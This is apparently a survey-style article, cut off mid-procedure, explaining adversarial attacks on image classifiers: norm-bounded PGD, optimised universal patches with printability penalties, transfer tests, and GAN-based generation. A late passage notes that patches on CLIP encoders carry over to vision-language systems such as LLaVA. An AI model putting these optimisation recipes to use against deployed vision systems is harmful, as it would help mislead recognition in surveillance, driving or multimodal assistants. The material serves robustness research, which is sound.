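# Adversarial patches and generated adversarial images: attacks on image classifiers without a noise limit

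## What does a norm bound allow, and why look beyond it?

Adversarial patches and generated adversarial images are two kinds of input that make an image classifier answer wrongly. An image classifier is a program, now almost always a neural network, that takes a picture and returns a number for each possible class. The numbers add up to one, so people read them as probabilities, and the class with the largest number is the classifier's answer. An adversarial example is an input that someone has built to make the classifier give an answer that people would call wrong. The best-known example, which Wiyatno, Xu and colleagues (2019) reproduce in their review *Adversarial Examples in Modern Machine Learning*, is a photograph of a panda with faint, calculated noise added. People still see a panda in it, but the network GoogLeNet labelled it a gibbon with high confidence.

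Most research on the subject follows the panda example. The attacker starts with a picture that the classifier gets right and may change it only within a small limit, which is fixed in advance and measured by a norm (a mathematical measure of size). A patch breaks this rule by overwriting a small area with any pattern. A generated image departs further from the rule, since it may have no original to stay close to.

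### Measuring a change

A digital colour picture is a long list of numbers, three per pixel (red, green and blue), and it is convenient to scale them so that each runs from 0 to 1. Subtract the original picture from the altered one and the result is a list of changes, which researchers usually boil down to one number in one of these ways:

- **L-infinity** is the largest single change in the list. A limit of 8/255 lets every value move by up to 8 of the 255 steps between darkest and brightest, and it makes no difference how many values move.
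- **L2** is ordinary straight-line distance: square every change, add up the squares, take the root.
- **L0** is a count of the values that changed at all, by however much.

*Quantifying Perceptual Distortion of Adversarial Examples* (2019) gives the typical L-infinity limits as 0.3 for MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, and 8/255 for CIFAR-10, a collection of tiny colour photographs. The MNIST limit is nearly a third of the full pixel range, so a change that this literature calls small can still be visible. Researchers did not choose the L0, L2 and L-infinity norms to match human eyesight. *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (2016), which built attacks for all three, acknowledges that no distance metric perfectly measures what people find similar.

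### How an attacker uses up the allowance

The usual method for finding a harmful change within the limit is projected gradient descent, or PGD, and the standard account of it is by Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*. It works on the classifier's loss, a number that grows as the probability of the right class shrinks. With an L-infinity limit ε, the procedure runs like this:

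1. Start from the original picture, or from a random point within ε of it.
2. Compute the gradient of the loss, which tells for each pixel value whether raising it would push the loss up or down.
3. Move every value by a small fixed step α in whichever direction raises the loss.
4. Where a value has strayed further than ε from the original, pull it back to the limit. (This is the projection. Values also have to stay between 0 and 1.)
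5. Go back to step 2, and stop after a set number of rounds.

In symbols, one round is

xₜ₊₁ = Π( xₜ + α · sign(∇ₓ L(xₜ, y)) )

where y is the right class, L the loss and Π the pulling-back. A single step of size ε is the older "fast gradient sign method", which produced the panda. To check whether the procedure was getting stuck on poor solutions, Mądry and colleagues ran it from 100,000 random starting points on each of several pictures. The final losses clustered tightly, with no outliers. They conjectured that no attack relying on gradients alone would do much better, and PGD has been the default test ever since: *Capability and Robustness Cannot Both Be Free* (2026), a paper on robot-control models, still calls its L-infinity version "the field-standard threat model".

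PGD needs the gradient, which can't be computed without the model's parameters. It is therefore a white-box attack, meaning that the attacker has access to those parameters. A black-box attacker doesn't, but may be able to submit images and see the model's answers. Such an attacker can build an adversarial example on their own model and try it on the target, a method called transfer. Wiyatno and colleagues note that this often works. NIST's taxonomy, *Adversarial Machine Learning* (2025), also uses the white-box and black-box categories.

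Attacks also differ in their aim and in how many images they work on. An untargeted attack succeeds if the classifier outputs any wrong class, while a targeted attack succeeds only if it outputs the wrong class the attacker chose. PGD becomes targeted if each step lowers the loss for the chosen class instead of raising it for the right one. PGD computes a new change for each image, whereas a universal pattern works on many images, including ones the attacker never saw. These differences affect how to interpret an attack success rate, the share of trials in which the attack achieves its aim. A universal, targeted, black-box attack that works half the time may be more impressive than a white-box, untargeted one that works every time.

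### What the limit is for

An attacker with no limit could change a classifier's answer by swapping a photograph of a cat for one of a dog, but the new answer would be correct. *Position* (Rando, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), a paper on the state of the field, describes the norm as a proxy for keeping the picture visually similar, which rules out such swaps. If the change is small enough, one can assume that the true class hasn't changed, so any change in the answer is an error. A computer can therefore score ten thousand attacks overnight without anyone looking at the pictures.

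Song, Kushman and colleagues (2018), in *Constructing Unrestricted Adversarial Examples with Generative Models*, wrote this assumption out and then dropped it. Let f(x) be the classifier's label for a picture x, and o(x) the label that people would give it. Let O be the set of all pictures that look realistic to people, and T a set of labelled test pictures. Their two definitions are, in substance:

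- A **perturbation-based adversarial example** is a picture x in O for which there is some x′ in T with ‖x − x′‖ ≤ ε and f(x′) = o(x′) = o(x) ≠ f(x).
- An **unrestricted adversarial example** is any picture x in O with o(x) ≠ f(x).

For a realistic picture x, the unrestricted definition requires only that o(x) ≠ f(x). The perturbation-based definition requires this too, along with a nearby test picture that the classifier gets right and that people label the same way as x. Every perturbation-based example is therefore also an unrestricted one. But a realistic new picture of a panda, far from anything in T, that the classifier labels a gibbon meets only the unrestricted definition. The same is true of a photograph with a patch in it, provided that people still find it realistic and still give it its old label.

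When x is close to a test picture x′, its true label o(x) comes from the dataset. Without x′, a person has to label the image, and Song and colleagues paid crowd workers to do so. The larger set also includes many images that no attacker made, since any ordinary photograph that the classifier gets wrong satisfies o(x) ≠ f(x).

### A patch against noise, in numbers

Take a colour picture of 224 by 224 pixels, a common input size for classifiers. It holds 224 × 224 × 3 = 150,528 values. Compare what an L-infinity limit of 8/255 allows with what a square patch of 50 by 50 pixels allows:

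| | Noise up to 8/255 | Patch of 50 × 50 pixels |
|---|---|---|
| Values that may change | 150,528 (all) | 7,500 (about 5%) |
| Largest change to one value | about 0.03 | 1 |
| Largest possible L2 change | about 12.2 | about 86.6 |

The L2 figures are the size of the change times the square root of the number of values: 8/255 × √150,528 for the noise and 1 × √7,500 for the patch. (The patch only reaches 86.6 if every value under it flips from one end of the range to the other. Over a mid-grey background each value can move by at most 0.5, and the maximum is half as large.)

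Each attacker can make changes that the other can't. The noise attacker can change all 150,528 values, but can only dim a white area slightly, not turn it black. The patch attacker can turn a white area black, but can't reach 95% of the values. A guarantee against one attacker therefore doesn't imply a guarantee against the other.

Raising the limit until it covers patches would also allow many other changes. In L-infinity, the limit would have to be 1, which lets an attacker replace the entire picture. In L2 it would have to be 86.6, which isn't much better. If a photograph's values differ from their average by 0.2 (root-mean-square, a moderate contrast), a flat sheet of its average tone is only about 78 away, so the attacker could wipe the picture blank. Even a modest L2 distance of 12.2 covers very different changes, since flipping a 7 by 7 square from black to white moves the image about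 as far as adding the faint noise over the whole frame. L0 fits patches best of the three, because a limit of 7,500 values admits every patch of this size. But it also admits the same number of changed values scattered across the image, which nobody can print on a sticker.

### Does any real attacker need to be subtle?

The arithmetic shows that patches fall outside the usual rules. Whether that is a reason to dismiss patches or to change the rules depends on who the attackers are. In the central text on this question, *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research*, Gilmer, Adams and colleagues (2018) looked at more than fifty papers that propose defences against small changes, many of them justified on security grounds, and asked which real attackers would limit themselves to such changes.

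Gilmer and colleagues sorted attackers by their freedom of action and looked for a believable case of each kind. Someone who streams a pay-per-view boxing match past a copyright filter has to preserve the content, but viewers will tolerate cropping. A spammer has to deliver the advertisement but can write the rest of the message freely. A thief with a stolen phone can hold anything up to its face-recognition camera. They found no compelling case of an attacker who is given a picture and must alter it so that no human could tell. Being hard to notice often helps an attacker, by giving them time or deniability, but it wasn't a strict requirement in any of their cases.

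The usual example in this literature is a stop sign altered so that a self-driving car misreads it. The paper uses a photograph of a fallen stop sign to show that an attacker could knock the sign over instead. This takes no knowledge of machine learning and works in any light and from any angle, and wind already blows signs over. An attacker can also feed the system ordinary, unaltered pictures until it gets one wrong, which the paper calls the "test set attack". Many of the surveyed defences make this attack easier because they raise the error rate on ordinary pictures.

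Another complaint is that these norms are poor measures of how noticeable a change is. Hardly anyone will notice if a picture shifts sideways by one pixel, yet for most pictures the change is large in every one of these norms. Good scores under the norm also had not carried over to other attacks. Gilmer and colleagues tested what was then the strongest L-infinity defence for MNIST, made by Mądry's group. When they altered only background pixels, leaving each digit plainly legible, the model's accuracy fell to zero. When they drew a randomly oriented line across the digit, without access to the model's parameters, it took a median of six tries to produce an error.

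Within a year, Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019) replied in *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*. They concede that the norm-bounded attacker is "highly limited" and doesn't match real threats, but defend it because it is well defined. Two groups that test against L-infinity changes of 8/255 are testing the same thing, and others can refute a claim of resistance. They add that a model which fails this test will almost certainly fail more realistic ones. *RobustBench* (2020), a public ranking of defended models, likewise calls resistance to small changes necessary but not sufficient. The two sides of the debate overlapped. Ian Goodfellow co-wrote both Gilmer's paper and the reply, and Gilmer and colleagues acknowledged that a quantifiable rule had made follow-up research easier.

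The argument that a norm limit makes results comparable is strong and has aged well. Rando and colleagues complain that researchers attacking language models, where no such limit exists, can no longer compare one attack or defence with another. However, robustness within a norm limit is easier to define exactly than to measure, because finding the worst change within the limit is intractable in general. In practice, a "robust" model is often one that PGD failed to break, and Gilmer and colleagues count 18 published defences that later attacks showed to be weaker than claimed.

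Whether resistance to small noise is "necessary" depends on what the attacker can do. It is necessary against an attacker who may submit any realistic picture, because that attacker may also submit slightly altered versions. It isn't strictly necessary against someone who can only put up a sticker, since that person can't add noise to the whole frame, and a model could in principle resist every sticker and still be fooled by noise. For patches, the claim that it is "almost certainly" necessary is therefore an empirical conjecture.

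Later evidence on real attackers mostly favours Gilmer's side, but it cuts further than patch researchers might like. *Evasion Adversarial Attacks Remain Impractical Against ML-based Network Intrusion Detection Systems* (2023) cites work by Apruzzese and colleagues, from academia and industry together, who could not identify a single real attacker who computes gradients. The usual recipes for patches and generated images rely on gradients as well. What can be said for the patch is that the computing happens once, and after that anyone with a printer can use the result. Brown, Mané and colleagues (2017), who introduced it in *Adversarial Patch*, also point out that many systems run with no human checking each input, so that a conspicuous attack may cost the attacker nothing. (Gilmer is one of the authors there too.)

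### Where generated images come from

A patch attacker changes only a small area of a scene, and can reasonably hope that people will still label the scene as before. An attacker who generates the whole image has no unchanged area to rely on. Their only constraint is that the image must look like a member of its class, so they need a model of what such images look like.

Early work used a generative adversarial network (GAN), a pair of neural networks trained against each other. The generator turns a list of random numbers, called the latent code, into a picture. The discriminator receives a mixture of real and generated pictures and scores each for how real it looks. Training adjusts the discriminator to tell the two kinds apart better and the generator to make pictures that score higher. If training succeeds, the generator produces convincing pictures. Each latent code then yields one picture,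 and changing the code slightly usually changes the picture slightly, perhaps by thickening the stroke of a digit. An attacker can therefore search among codes instead of pixels.

Attacks also benefit from control over the class of the generated image. The generator that Song and colleagues used takes a class label alongside the latent code, and an extra classifier, trained with the other two networks, pushes its output towards the requested class. The attack then uses the requested label as the true one. This label is less reliable than one based on closeness to a labelled photograph, because generators sometimes produce a smudge, or a 4 that people read as a 9.

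Newer attacks mostly use diffusion models. To build one, researchers add random noise to real pictures over many small steps until hardly anything else is left, and train a network to undo the steps. To make a new picture, the network starts from pure noise and removes a little of it at each step. *Adversarially Guided Diffusion for LiDAR Range Image Synthesis* (2026) attributes the switch to picture quality, on which diffusion models overtook GANs. *ScoreAdv* (2025), itself a diffusion-based attack, says that image quality held back an early GAN attack. Working in steps also helps an attacker, who can nudge the half-finished picture towards the wrong class at each step, whereas a GAN turns a code into a picture in a single pass.

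## How is an adversarial patch made, and how often does it fool a classifier?

An attacker can make an adversarial patch without a generative model. Brown and colleagues used gradients, as PGD does, but searched for a universal pattern, one that works on average across many images and positions.

### Pasting and averaging

The method rests on a rule for pasting, which Brown and colleagues call the patch application operator and write A(p, x, l, t). It takes a patch p, an image x, a location l and a transformation t (a rotation, say, or a change of size), transforms the patch, and writes it over the image at that location. Sharma, Bian and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial Patch Attacks and Defences in Vision-Based Tasks*, give the general form of the overwriting step:

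x′ = (1 − m) ⊙ x + m ⊙ δ

Here δ is the pattern, m is a mask that equals 1 under the patch and 0 elsewhere, and ⊙ means multiplying pixel by pixel. The patch completely replaces the part of the picture it covers and leaves the rest unchanged. The mask can have any shape, so a round sticker is no harder to make than a square one.

Brown and colleagues then look for the patch

p̂ = arg max_p E_{x∼X, t∼T, l∼L} [ log Pr(ŷ | A(p, x, l, t)) ]

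where ŷ is the target class, for instance "toaster", X is a set of training images, T a range of transformations and L a range of locations. E stands for the average over random draws from all three. The best patch is therefore the one that gives "toaster" the highest average log-probability, whatever the background and wherever the patch lands. The logarithm has a useful effect here. Raising the probability of "toaster" from 0.1% to 1% improves the score as much as raising it from 10% to 100%, so the search gets a lot of credit for progress on images where the patch still fails badly.

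Nobody can compute this average exactly, because there are far too many combinations. The way round this is expectation over transformation, which Athalye and colleagues introduced in *Synthesizing Robust Adversarial Examples* (2017). Earlier adversarial examples had tended to stop working when the camera angle changed. Their remedy was to draw fresh random transformations at every step of the search and to follow the gradient for those. Brown and colleagues also draw a random background image each time, which is what makes the patch universal. The whole procedure runs like this:

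1. Start from any pattern.
2. Pick a training image, a location, an angle and a size at random.
3. Paste the patch into the image accordingly.
4. Run the classifier and compute the gradient of the target's log-probability with respect to the patch's own pixels. The classifier's parameters stay fixed.
5. Shift the patch's pixels a little in the direction that raises the log-probability.
6. Go back to step 2 and make new random choices.

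Making a patch doesn't require PGD's step of projecting back onto the noise limit, because there is no original image to stay close to. The patch's pixel values must still stay within the range of a real image. According to Sharma and colleagues, DPatch, an early patch against object detectors, left out this restriction, and the resulting pattern was not a valid image.

An attacker who doesn't have the target model can train one patch on several other models at once. The attacker adds up the log-probabilities from all of them, so a patch scores well only if it fools every one. The attacker then hopes the patch will also fool the target.

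Brown and colleagues also made disguised patches. Their formula adds the constraint ‖p − p_orig‖∞ < ε, an L-infinity limit on how far the patch, but not the rest of the image, can differ from a starting picture the attacker chooses. In the experiment they used a softer constraint, penalising L2 distance from a tie-dye pattern, and gave the patch the shape of a peace sign.

### Two penalties for printing

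Brown and colleagues acknowledge that they didn't optimise their patch for printers. Later work on patches often adds two penalties to the objective, and the search keeps these low while optimising for the main goal.

One penalty is total variation, which measures how much neighbouring pixels differ. *Robustness Analysis against Adversarial Patch Attacks in Fully Unmanned Stores* (2025), a paper on object detectors in shops without staff, defines it for a patch of N pixels as

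TV(p) = (1/N) Σ_{i,j} √( (p_{i,j+1} − p_{i,j})² + (p_{i+1,j} − p_{i,j})² )

A patch in one flat colour scores 0, while a chessboard with squares one pixel wide scores √2 at almost every pixel. Printing and photographing a patch usually destroys detail that fine, so a patch that depends on it would be useless once printed.

The other penalty, the non-printability score, deals with colour. It is older than Brown's patch: Sharif and colleagues devised it in 2016 for printed spectacle frames that fool face recognition. *Physical Adversarial Attack meets Computer Vision* (2022), a survey, gives it as

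NPS(p) = Σ_{c∈p} min_{k∈C} ‖c − k‖²

where C is a list of printable colours. For each pixel colour c in the patch, one finds the nearest colour k on the list, squares the distance between them, and adds up the results. *Fooling automated surveillance cameras* (2019) used both penalties to train a patch that hides people from a detector, and they fit into a classifier attack in the same way.

A good score may not mean that a patch will print accurately. *Printability-Constrained Adversarial Decals for Near-Nadir Aerial Perception* (2026) points out that the list C is normally a fixed reference palette, not a set of colours measured from the printer being used. *Brightness-Restricted Adversarial Attack Patch* (2023) simulated the effect of wrong colours by adding random errors of up to 20% to finished patches. The success rate of an ordinary patch fell from 89.4% to 83.3%, while that of a patch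 confined to 0.24 of the brightness range fell from 74.2% to 27.3%. Colour errors therefore seem to be a serious problem mainly for subdued patches. The simulation may underestimate the effect of real printing, since random errors partly cancel out between pixels, while a printer tends to shift all similar colours in the same direction.

### How can a few pixels outweigh a whole scene?

Brown and colleagues hypothesize that their patch works because it is much more salient to the network than any real object. A photograph may contain several objects, but the dataset gives it only one correct label. They argue that a network trained on such data has to learn which object is most salient, meaning roughly the one the label is likely to refer to.

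A toy network, invented here for illustration, divides a picture into 7 × 7 = 49 cells. It gives each cell a score for every class, using only what is inside that cell, then averages each class's 49 scores and outputs the class with the highest average. Suppose a banana fills 20 cells and each scores 3 for "banana", for a total of 60. A patch covers 4 of the other cells. For "toaster" to win, the "toaster" scores of those 4 cells must add up to more than 60, an average of more than 15 per cell.

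An ordinary toaster of the same size, whose cells also give 3 units each, would supply only 12 units against the banana's 60. To match the banana, each cell of the patch must be at least five times as toaster-like as a cell of the ordinary toaster. The toy network allows this because it sets no upper limit on what one cell can contribute. Photographs of real kitchens would never have revealed the problem.

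An attacker can make up for a weak pattern with a larger patch, since a patch on 8 cells needs only a little over 7.5 units per cell. Covering part of the banana also lowers the number of units needed. A patch that hides 4 banana cells removes 12 units and then needs just over 12 per cell.

Real networks combine evidence in much more complicated ways than averaging, so the toy model only shows that the hypothesis is coherent. Brown and colleagues predicted that if a patch works by being the most salient thing in view, an object detector, which labels each object separately, should report a toaster where the patch is and label everything else as before. Sharma and colleagues report that patches trained on classifiers do usually fail against detectors, which fits this prediction. But a patch can do more than draw attention to itself, at least when it is trained to. *From Vulnerability to Robustness*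 (2025), a newer survey, describes a patch by Lee and colleagues, trained on a detector, that suppresses nearly all detections in the image, including those of objects far from the patch.

### The digital tests of 2017

Brown and colleagues tested their patches on five classifiers: Inception v3, ResNet-50, Xception, VGG16 and VGG19. All of them date from 2014 to 2016, and all had learned from ImageNet, a collection of more than a million photographs in 1,000 classes. For each patch size, a computer pasted the patch at random places into 400 randomly chosen test images. A trial succeeded if the classifier answered with the target class. (The well-known photograph of a banana that a printed patch turns into a "toaster" was a separate experiment.)

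They compared four attacks:

- a patch trained on all five models together, with the success rate averaged over the five;
- a patch trained and tested on a single model;
- a patch trained on four models and tested on the fifth, as a black-box test;
- a plain picture of a toaster, as a control.

The control, a picture of the target object, did relatively poorly, so the trained patches achieve something that such a picture doesn't. The results were plotted as curves, and *LaVAN* (Karmon, Zoran and Goldberg, 2018) summarizes the main ones. With white-box access, it reports, a patch had to cover about 10% of the image to work in about 90% of trials, and a disguised patch needed about 35% for a similar result. In a 224 by 224 pixel image, these are squares with sides of about 71 and 133 pixels. With 400 trials, sampling error on a rate of 90% is about three percentage points either way, so chance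 hardly affects the comparison.

Disguising the patch thus required three and a half times the area. The held-out test deserves more caution than the others because VGG16 and VGG19 have nearly the same design and differ mainly in depth. When one of them was the unseen model, the other was among the four models used to train the patch, which made for an easy black-box test.

### Patches for one image and one place

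A patch has to be much larger if it must work everywhere. Brown and colleagues mention an experiment in which Su and colleagues changed only one pixel in each 32-by-32-pixel image. According to Karmon and colleagues, this could make the classifier give some wrong answer on about 70% of the images, but a wrong answer chosen in advance on only 20 to 30%.

Karmon and colleagues attacked Inception v3 with patches of 42 by 42 pixels in images of 299 by 299, about 2% of the area. They placed the patches near the corners to avoid covering the main object. Unlike Brown's search, theirs both raises the score of the target class and lowers the score of whichever class is currently highest. (In the toy network, if each of 4 patch cells also contributed minus 5 units to "banana", "toaster" would have to beat only 40 units, or just over 10 per cell.) Their search uses the raw scores, before the network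 converts them into probabilities, which they found made it faster.

In one set of experiments, Karmon and colleagues made each patch for a single image and a single position. The classifier chose the target class in 91% of cases, and with at least 90% confidence in 79%. (The paper gives the number of cases as both 100 and 110.) When they moved a patch sideways by a single pixel, the classifier went back to its original answer with high confidence. This is good evidence that averaging over positions helps, since without it the search finds patterns that depend on exact alignment with the surrounding pixels.

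They then made universal patches of the same size for 14 target classes, using a random image and a random place at every step. They tested the patches on 100 unseen images, always in the bottom right corner. The results depend heavily on whether pixel values may go beyond the range from 0 to 1. Values outside that range are allowed in what they call the network domain but not in the image domain, and no image file or camera can produce them.

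| Universal patch, 2% of the image | Network domain | Image domain |
|---|---|---|
| Answer is the target class | 89% | 74.1% |
| Answer is the target class, with at least 90% confidence | 43% | 28.3% |
| Answer is no longer the original class | 100% | 78.9% |

Only the image-domain figures describe an attack that someone could carry out with an actual picture. The 74% success rate is still striking, because the patches covered only a fiftieth of the image, compared with a tenth for Brown's. But Karmon and colleagues had an easier task, since each patch had to fool only one model from a fixed corner of the image and didn't have to work when rotated or resized.

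The average also hides large differences between classes. On pictures of bananas, the image-domain patch for "baseball" gave its target an average probability of 0.98, while the one for "volcano" gave its target 0.06. Almost every patch failed on pictures of academic gowns. Karmon and colleagues tentatively suggest that a class with a distinctive local texture fits into a small square more easily than one that depends on overall shape. Many of their patches do look like miniature versions of the target, with fur, eyes or beaks. The success rate of a "toaster" patch may therefore be a poor guide to the rate for another target class.

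A more recent attack, *IAP* (Dutta and Zhang, 2025), makes a new patch for each image and aims to make it hard to see. It first chooses where to put the patch. For every possible position, it divides each pixel's importance to the classifier's correct answer by how readily people would notice a change there, adds up the results, and chooses the position with the highest total. It measures importance with Grad-CAM, a method that produces a heat map of the regions behind a classifier's answer, and it estimates how noticeable a change would be by assuming that busy texture hides changes well.

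The patch starts as the pixels already in its place. The search then minimises a loss that combines the error on the target class, the negative of the error on the true class, and a penalty for visible change. Each update changes a pixel's red, green and blue values using their averaged gradient, to preserve the basic colour. The search stops when the classifier's confidence in the target class reaches 90%, or after 1,000 steps, with up to three restarts.

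The standard patch measures 84 by 84 pixels in an image of 224 by 224, which is 14% of the area. Dutta and Zhang tested 1,000 ImageNet images that the classifiers had labelled correctly, using white-box access and "toaster" as the target. The attack succeeded on 99.5% of them with ResNet-50 and 99.1% with VGG16. They also varied the patch size on another model, Swin Transformer Base, where the success rate was 72.2% for a patch covering 2% of the image, 90.7% for 4%, and 99.4% for 14%.

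These rates can't be compared directly with those for universal patches, because the tests differ. When Brown or Karmon and colleagues test a universal patch, they apply a finished pattern to images that were not used to make it. Dutta and Zhang search for a pattern that fools the classifier on one particular image, then score it on that same image. A rate of 99% means that the search almost never fails, and it depends in part on how long the search runs. With a patch covering 6% of the image, the rate rose from 86.0% after 500 steps to 98.6% after 3,500.

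An attacker who makes a patch for one image must have the exact picture before the classifier receives it, and must be able to insert the patch at the right pixel. Making the patch takes about 19 seconds per image on a high-end graphics processor, while a universal patch needs no further computation once it exists. Dutta and Zhang list success rates of 97.9% to 100% for Brown's attack with a patch covering 14% of the image, but they don't state whether they trained one patch for all images or a new one for each, so even comparing rates within the same paper can be misleading.

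### Is the patch really what the network responds to?

Karmon and colleagues also used their patches to test the salience hypothesis, which holds that a patch works by dominating the network's response. For 2,800 patched images, they computed which pixels would have to change to restore the original answer or remove the target class. Most of the change fell outside the patch, contrary to the hypothesis. The 42 by 42 pixel square with the most activity overlapped the patch in under 1% of images by most of their measures, and in at most 5.4% by any measure. A square placed at random would overlap a patch in the corner 2 or 3% of the time.

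This result is not enough to invalidate Brown's claim, although Sharma and colleagues treat it as if it were. In the toy network, adding a unit of evidence to any of the 49 cells changes the average by the same amount. A search for the smallest change that restores "banana" would therefore spread its changes over the whole picture, even though the 4 patch cells supply all the evidence for "toaster". The gradient shows where a small change would affect the answer, which can differ from the part of the picture that produced it.

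Grad-CAM heat maps come closer to measuring what produced the answer, since they take into account how strongly each region is active. Dutta and Zhang found that the hottest point lay outside their patch in about 70% of images, ranging from 54% for ResNet-50 to 81% for Swin Transformer Base. Their patch covers 14% of the image, so a random point would miss it 86% of the time. On average, the hottest point therefore fell inside the patch about twice as often as chance would predict, although Dutta and Zhang present the result as evidence against salience. They had placed the patch where the classifier was already sensitive, which could account for some of this. Their illustration contrasts these heat maps with those for Brown's patch, which does draw the hottest point.

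An attacker can manipulate heat maps too. *From Vulnerability to Robustness* describes work by Kang and colleagues, who optimised patches to change both the classifier's answer and the Grad-CAM heat map. The salience hypothesis is probably a fair account of large, garish, universal patches, but it need not hold for every patch. A defence that looks for the most salient region depends on it always holding.

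### How well do patches transfer?

Most of the attacks above assume access to the target model's parameters. *ImageNet-Patch* (Pintor, Angioni and colleagues, 2022) is the largest test of attacks without that access. It provides ten universal patches for ten target classes, including "banana", "cup" and "electric guitar", so that others can test a model without running an attack themselves. Each patch measures 50 by 50 pixels, or 5% of a 224 by 224 image.

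They trained every patch jointly on three older and fairly small networks, AlexNet, ResNet18 and SqueezeNet, with random rotations of up to 22.5 degrees and random shifts. Twenty training images per patch were enough. They then pasted each of the ten patches into the same 5,000 test images, for 50,000 trials per model, and tested 127 models. The table gives results for some of the models that they report in detail. The last column counts trials in which the target class was among the model's five highest-scoring answers.

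| Model | Accuracy without patch | Accuracy with patch | Answer is the target | Target in top five |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet (used in training) | 56.2% | 11.3% | 25.6% | 50.4% |
| ResNet18 (used in training) | 69.7% | 28.9% | 43.1% | 73.9% |
| SqueezeNet (used in training) | 58.0% | 9.4% | 61.0% | 86.5% |
| GoogLeNet | 69.7% | 46.9% | 9.0% | 32.6% |
| MobileNet | 73.7% | 54.1% | 1.7% | 8.3% |
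| Inception v3 | 69.6% | 41.2% | 10.6% | 31.7% |
| ResNet-50, trained to resist small noise (Salman and colleagues) | 64.1% | 48.6% | 0.3% | 1.7% |
| Model trained on far more data (Yalniz and colleagues) | 83.8% | 77.4% | 0.8% | 7.3% |

These patches transfer poorly as targeted attacks. On the twelve unfamiliar models that Pintor and colleagues tabulate, the target class ranked first in at most 10.6% of trials, and often in under 1%. The patches were better at causing errors of any kind, and lowered the accuracy of GoogLeNet, MobileNet and Inception v3 by about 20 to 28 percentage points each. Part of that loss occurs because any square of 50 by 50 pixels hides some of the image, so Pintor and colleagues compared their patches with random ones. A model's accuracy on clean images closely predicted its accuracy on images with random patches, but predicted its accuracy less closely when the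 patches were optimised.

The low targeted rates don't prove that the newer models are safe. Pintor and colleagues describe their benchmark as a quick approximation and say that attacking a model directly would measure its robustness more accurately. A patch made on AlexNet, which dates from 2012, may fail on a much later network because the two respond to different patterns. A patch made for the later network could still succeed. The patches also weren't especially strong, since their targeted rates stayed at 61% or below even on the three models they were trained on.

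An attacker who can submit images to the target has better options than blind transfer. Dutta and Zhang started with a patch made for one image on ResNet-50, then refined it by submitting slightly varied versions to the target and estimating the gradient from the changes in the output. With a patch covering 14% of the image and up to 12,000 submissions per image, they caused wrong answers on 89% (EfficientNet) to 97% (VGG13) of 500 images per model. These rates are for an untargeted attack, so they aren't comparable with the targeted rates in the table. *From Vulnerability to Robustness* lists a method called HardBeat that makes universal patches using only the target's predicted labels, not its probabilities. It also describes a patch, found by random search, made of two thin crossed strips that extend towards the corners of the image.

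Sharma and colleagues describe DiAP, a method that builds a patch without any of the target model's training images. It didn't outperform Brown's original when its makers compared the two with white-box access.

### Vision transformers and CLIP

Most of the models discussed so far are convolutional networks, which combine neighbouring pixels first and distant ones only in later layers. A vision transformer cuts the image into square tiles (also called patches in the literature) and, in the standard design, lets every tile exchange information with every other from the first layer on. In principle, this could make it more vulnerable, because an adversarial patch could influence the whole image at once, or less vulnerable, because the network could learn to give a strange tile little weight.

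The design of the Swin Transformer, a 2021 variant in which tiles at first exchange information only within small windows, offered no visible protection against recent white-box attacks. Dutta and Zhang made the Tiny version label 99.6% of images "toaster", about the same as with ResNet-50, using patches made for each image and covering 14% of it. When they reran Brown's attack at the same patch size, it succeeded on 99.8% of images with the Tiny version and 97.9% with the Base version.

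*Vision Transformers* (2025) finds much more variation among standard vision transformers. The attack was untargeted, so the patch only had to stop the classifier from recognising a person. With the patch in place, the share of "person" images that each model missed ranged from 40.04% to over 99%. The researchers link the differences to the amount of pre-training data and the pre-training method. That is plausible, but models that differ in their training data tend to differ in other ways too, so a correlation across a handful of them can't isolate the cause. The miss rates also include images that the model would have missed without the patch, which inflates the figures somewhat.

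CLIP-type models need a different kind of test because they have no fixed list of classes. CLIP has an image encoder and a text encoder, which researchers train together on captioned pictures so that a picture and its caption get similar lists of numbers. In zero-shot classification, the user writes the candidate classes as short texts, and the prediction is the text whose numbers are closest to the picture's. The answer depends on which classes the user wrote, so a reusable patch has to disturb the image encoder's output in a way that also works for lists of classes the attacker hasn't seen.

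*X-Transfer Attacks* (2025) takes this approach. It covers universal attacks on CLIP image encoders, both as noise over the whole image and as a patch, trained in a single pass through ImageNet pictures. The attacks are tested on convolutional networks and vision transformers, in both zero-shot classification and caption retrieval. They are also tested on systems that answer questions about images, such as LLaVA and BLIP2, which connect an existing image encoder to a language model. LLaVA uses one of OpenAI's published CLIP encoders, so an attacker can have white-box access to the part that processes the picture even when the rest of a system is closed.

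## How do generative networks make adversarial images without a noise limit?

Attackers use generative networks in two ways. Some train a network to output faint noise, which they add to an existing photograph, so the noise limit still applies. Others drop the limit and use a network to produce the whole picture.

### Generators that output bounded noise

Xiao, Li and colleagues (2018), in *Generating Adversarial Examples with Adversarial Networks*, introduced the best-known noise generator, AdvGAN. Its generator G takes a photograph x and outputs a list of changes, G(x). The attacker then submits x + G(x) to the classifier. Training minimises a sum of three losses:

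L = L_adv + α · L_GAN + β · L_hinge

L_adv is small when the classifier assigns x + G(x) to the attacker's target class. L_GAN comes from a discriminator that compares the altered images with real ones. L_hinge is the average of max(0, ‖G(x)‖₂ − c), which is zero while the L2 size of the noise stays below c and grows as the noise exceeds c. In their experiments, Xiao and colleagues also kept the noise within the usual L-infinity limits for MNIST and CIFAR-10.

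A trained generator is faster than PGD because it needs only one pass per photograph. It also needs no further access to the target's parameters. It altered 1,000 photographs in under 0.01 seconds, while an attack that optimises each one separately took more than three hours. An attacker without the parameters can train a copy of the target on the target's outputs and attack the copy. Xiao and colleagues found that this works much better if the copy keeps training on the target's outputs for the generator's latest pictures.

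AdvGAN starts from a real image and adds noise small enough that the image's true class stays the same, as with PGD. A later variant, *NODE-AdvGAN* (2024), also keeps the noise within a fixed limit.

### Searching for a code that fools the classifier

Song and colleagues generate the entire image without starting from a photograph. The generator g(z, y) of their auxiliary classifier GAN takes a latent code z and a requested label y. They trained the GAN on all the images in each dataset, including the test images, because they assumed that real attackers can collect many images.

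The generator then stays fixed while the attacker searches for a suitable code. The picture should show the requested class, called the source class, but the attacked classifier f should answer with the target class. The search runs like this:

1. Draw a random code z⁰ and start from z = z⁰.
2. Generate the picture g(z, y_source) and compute the loss.
3. Trace the gradient of the loss back through the classifier and the generator to the code, and shift z a little in the direction that lowers the loss.
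4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 a fixed number of times (100 to 500 in their experiments).
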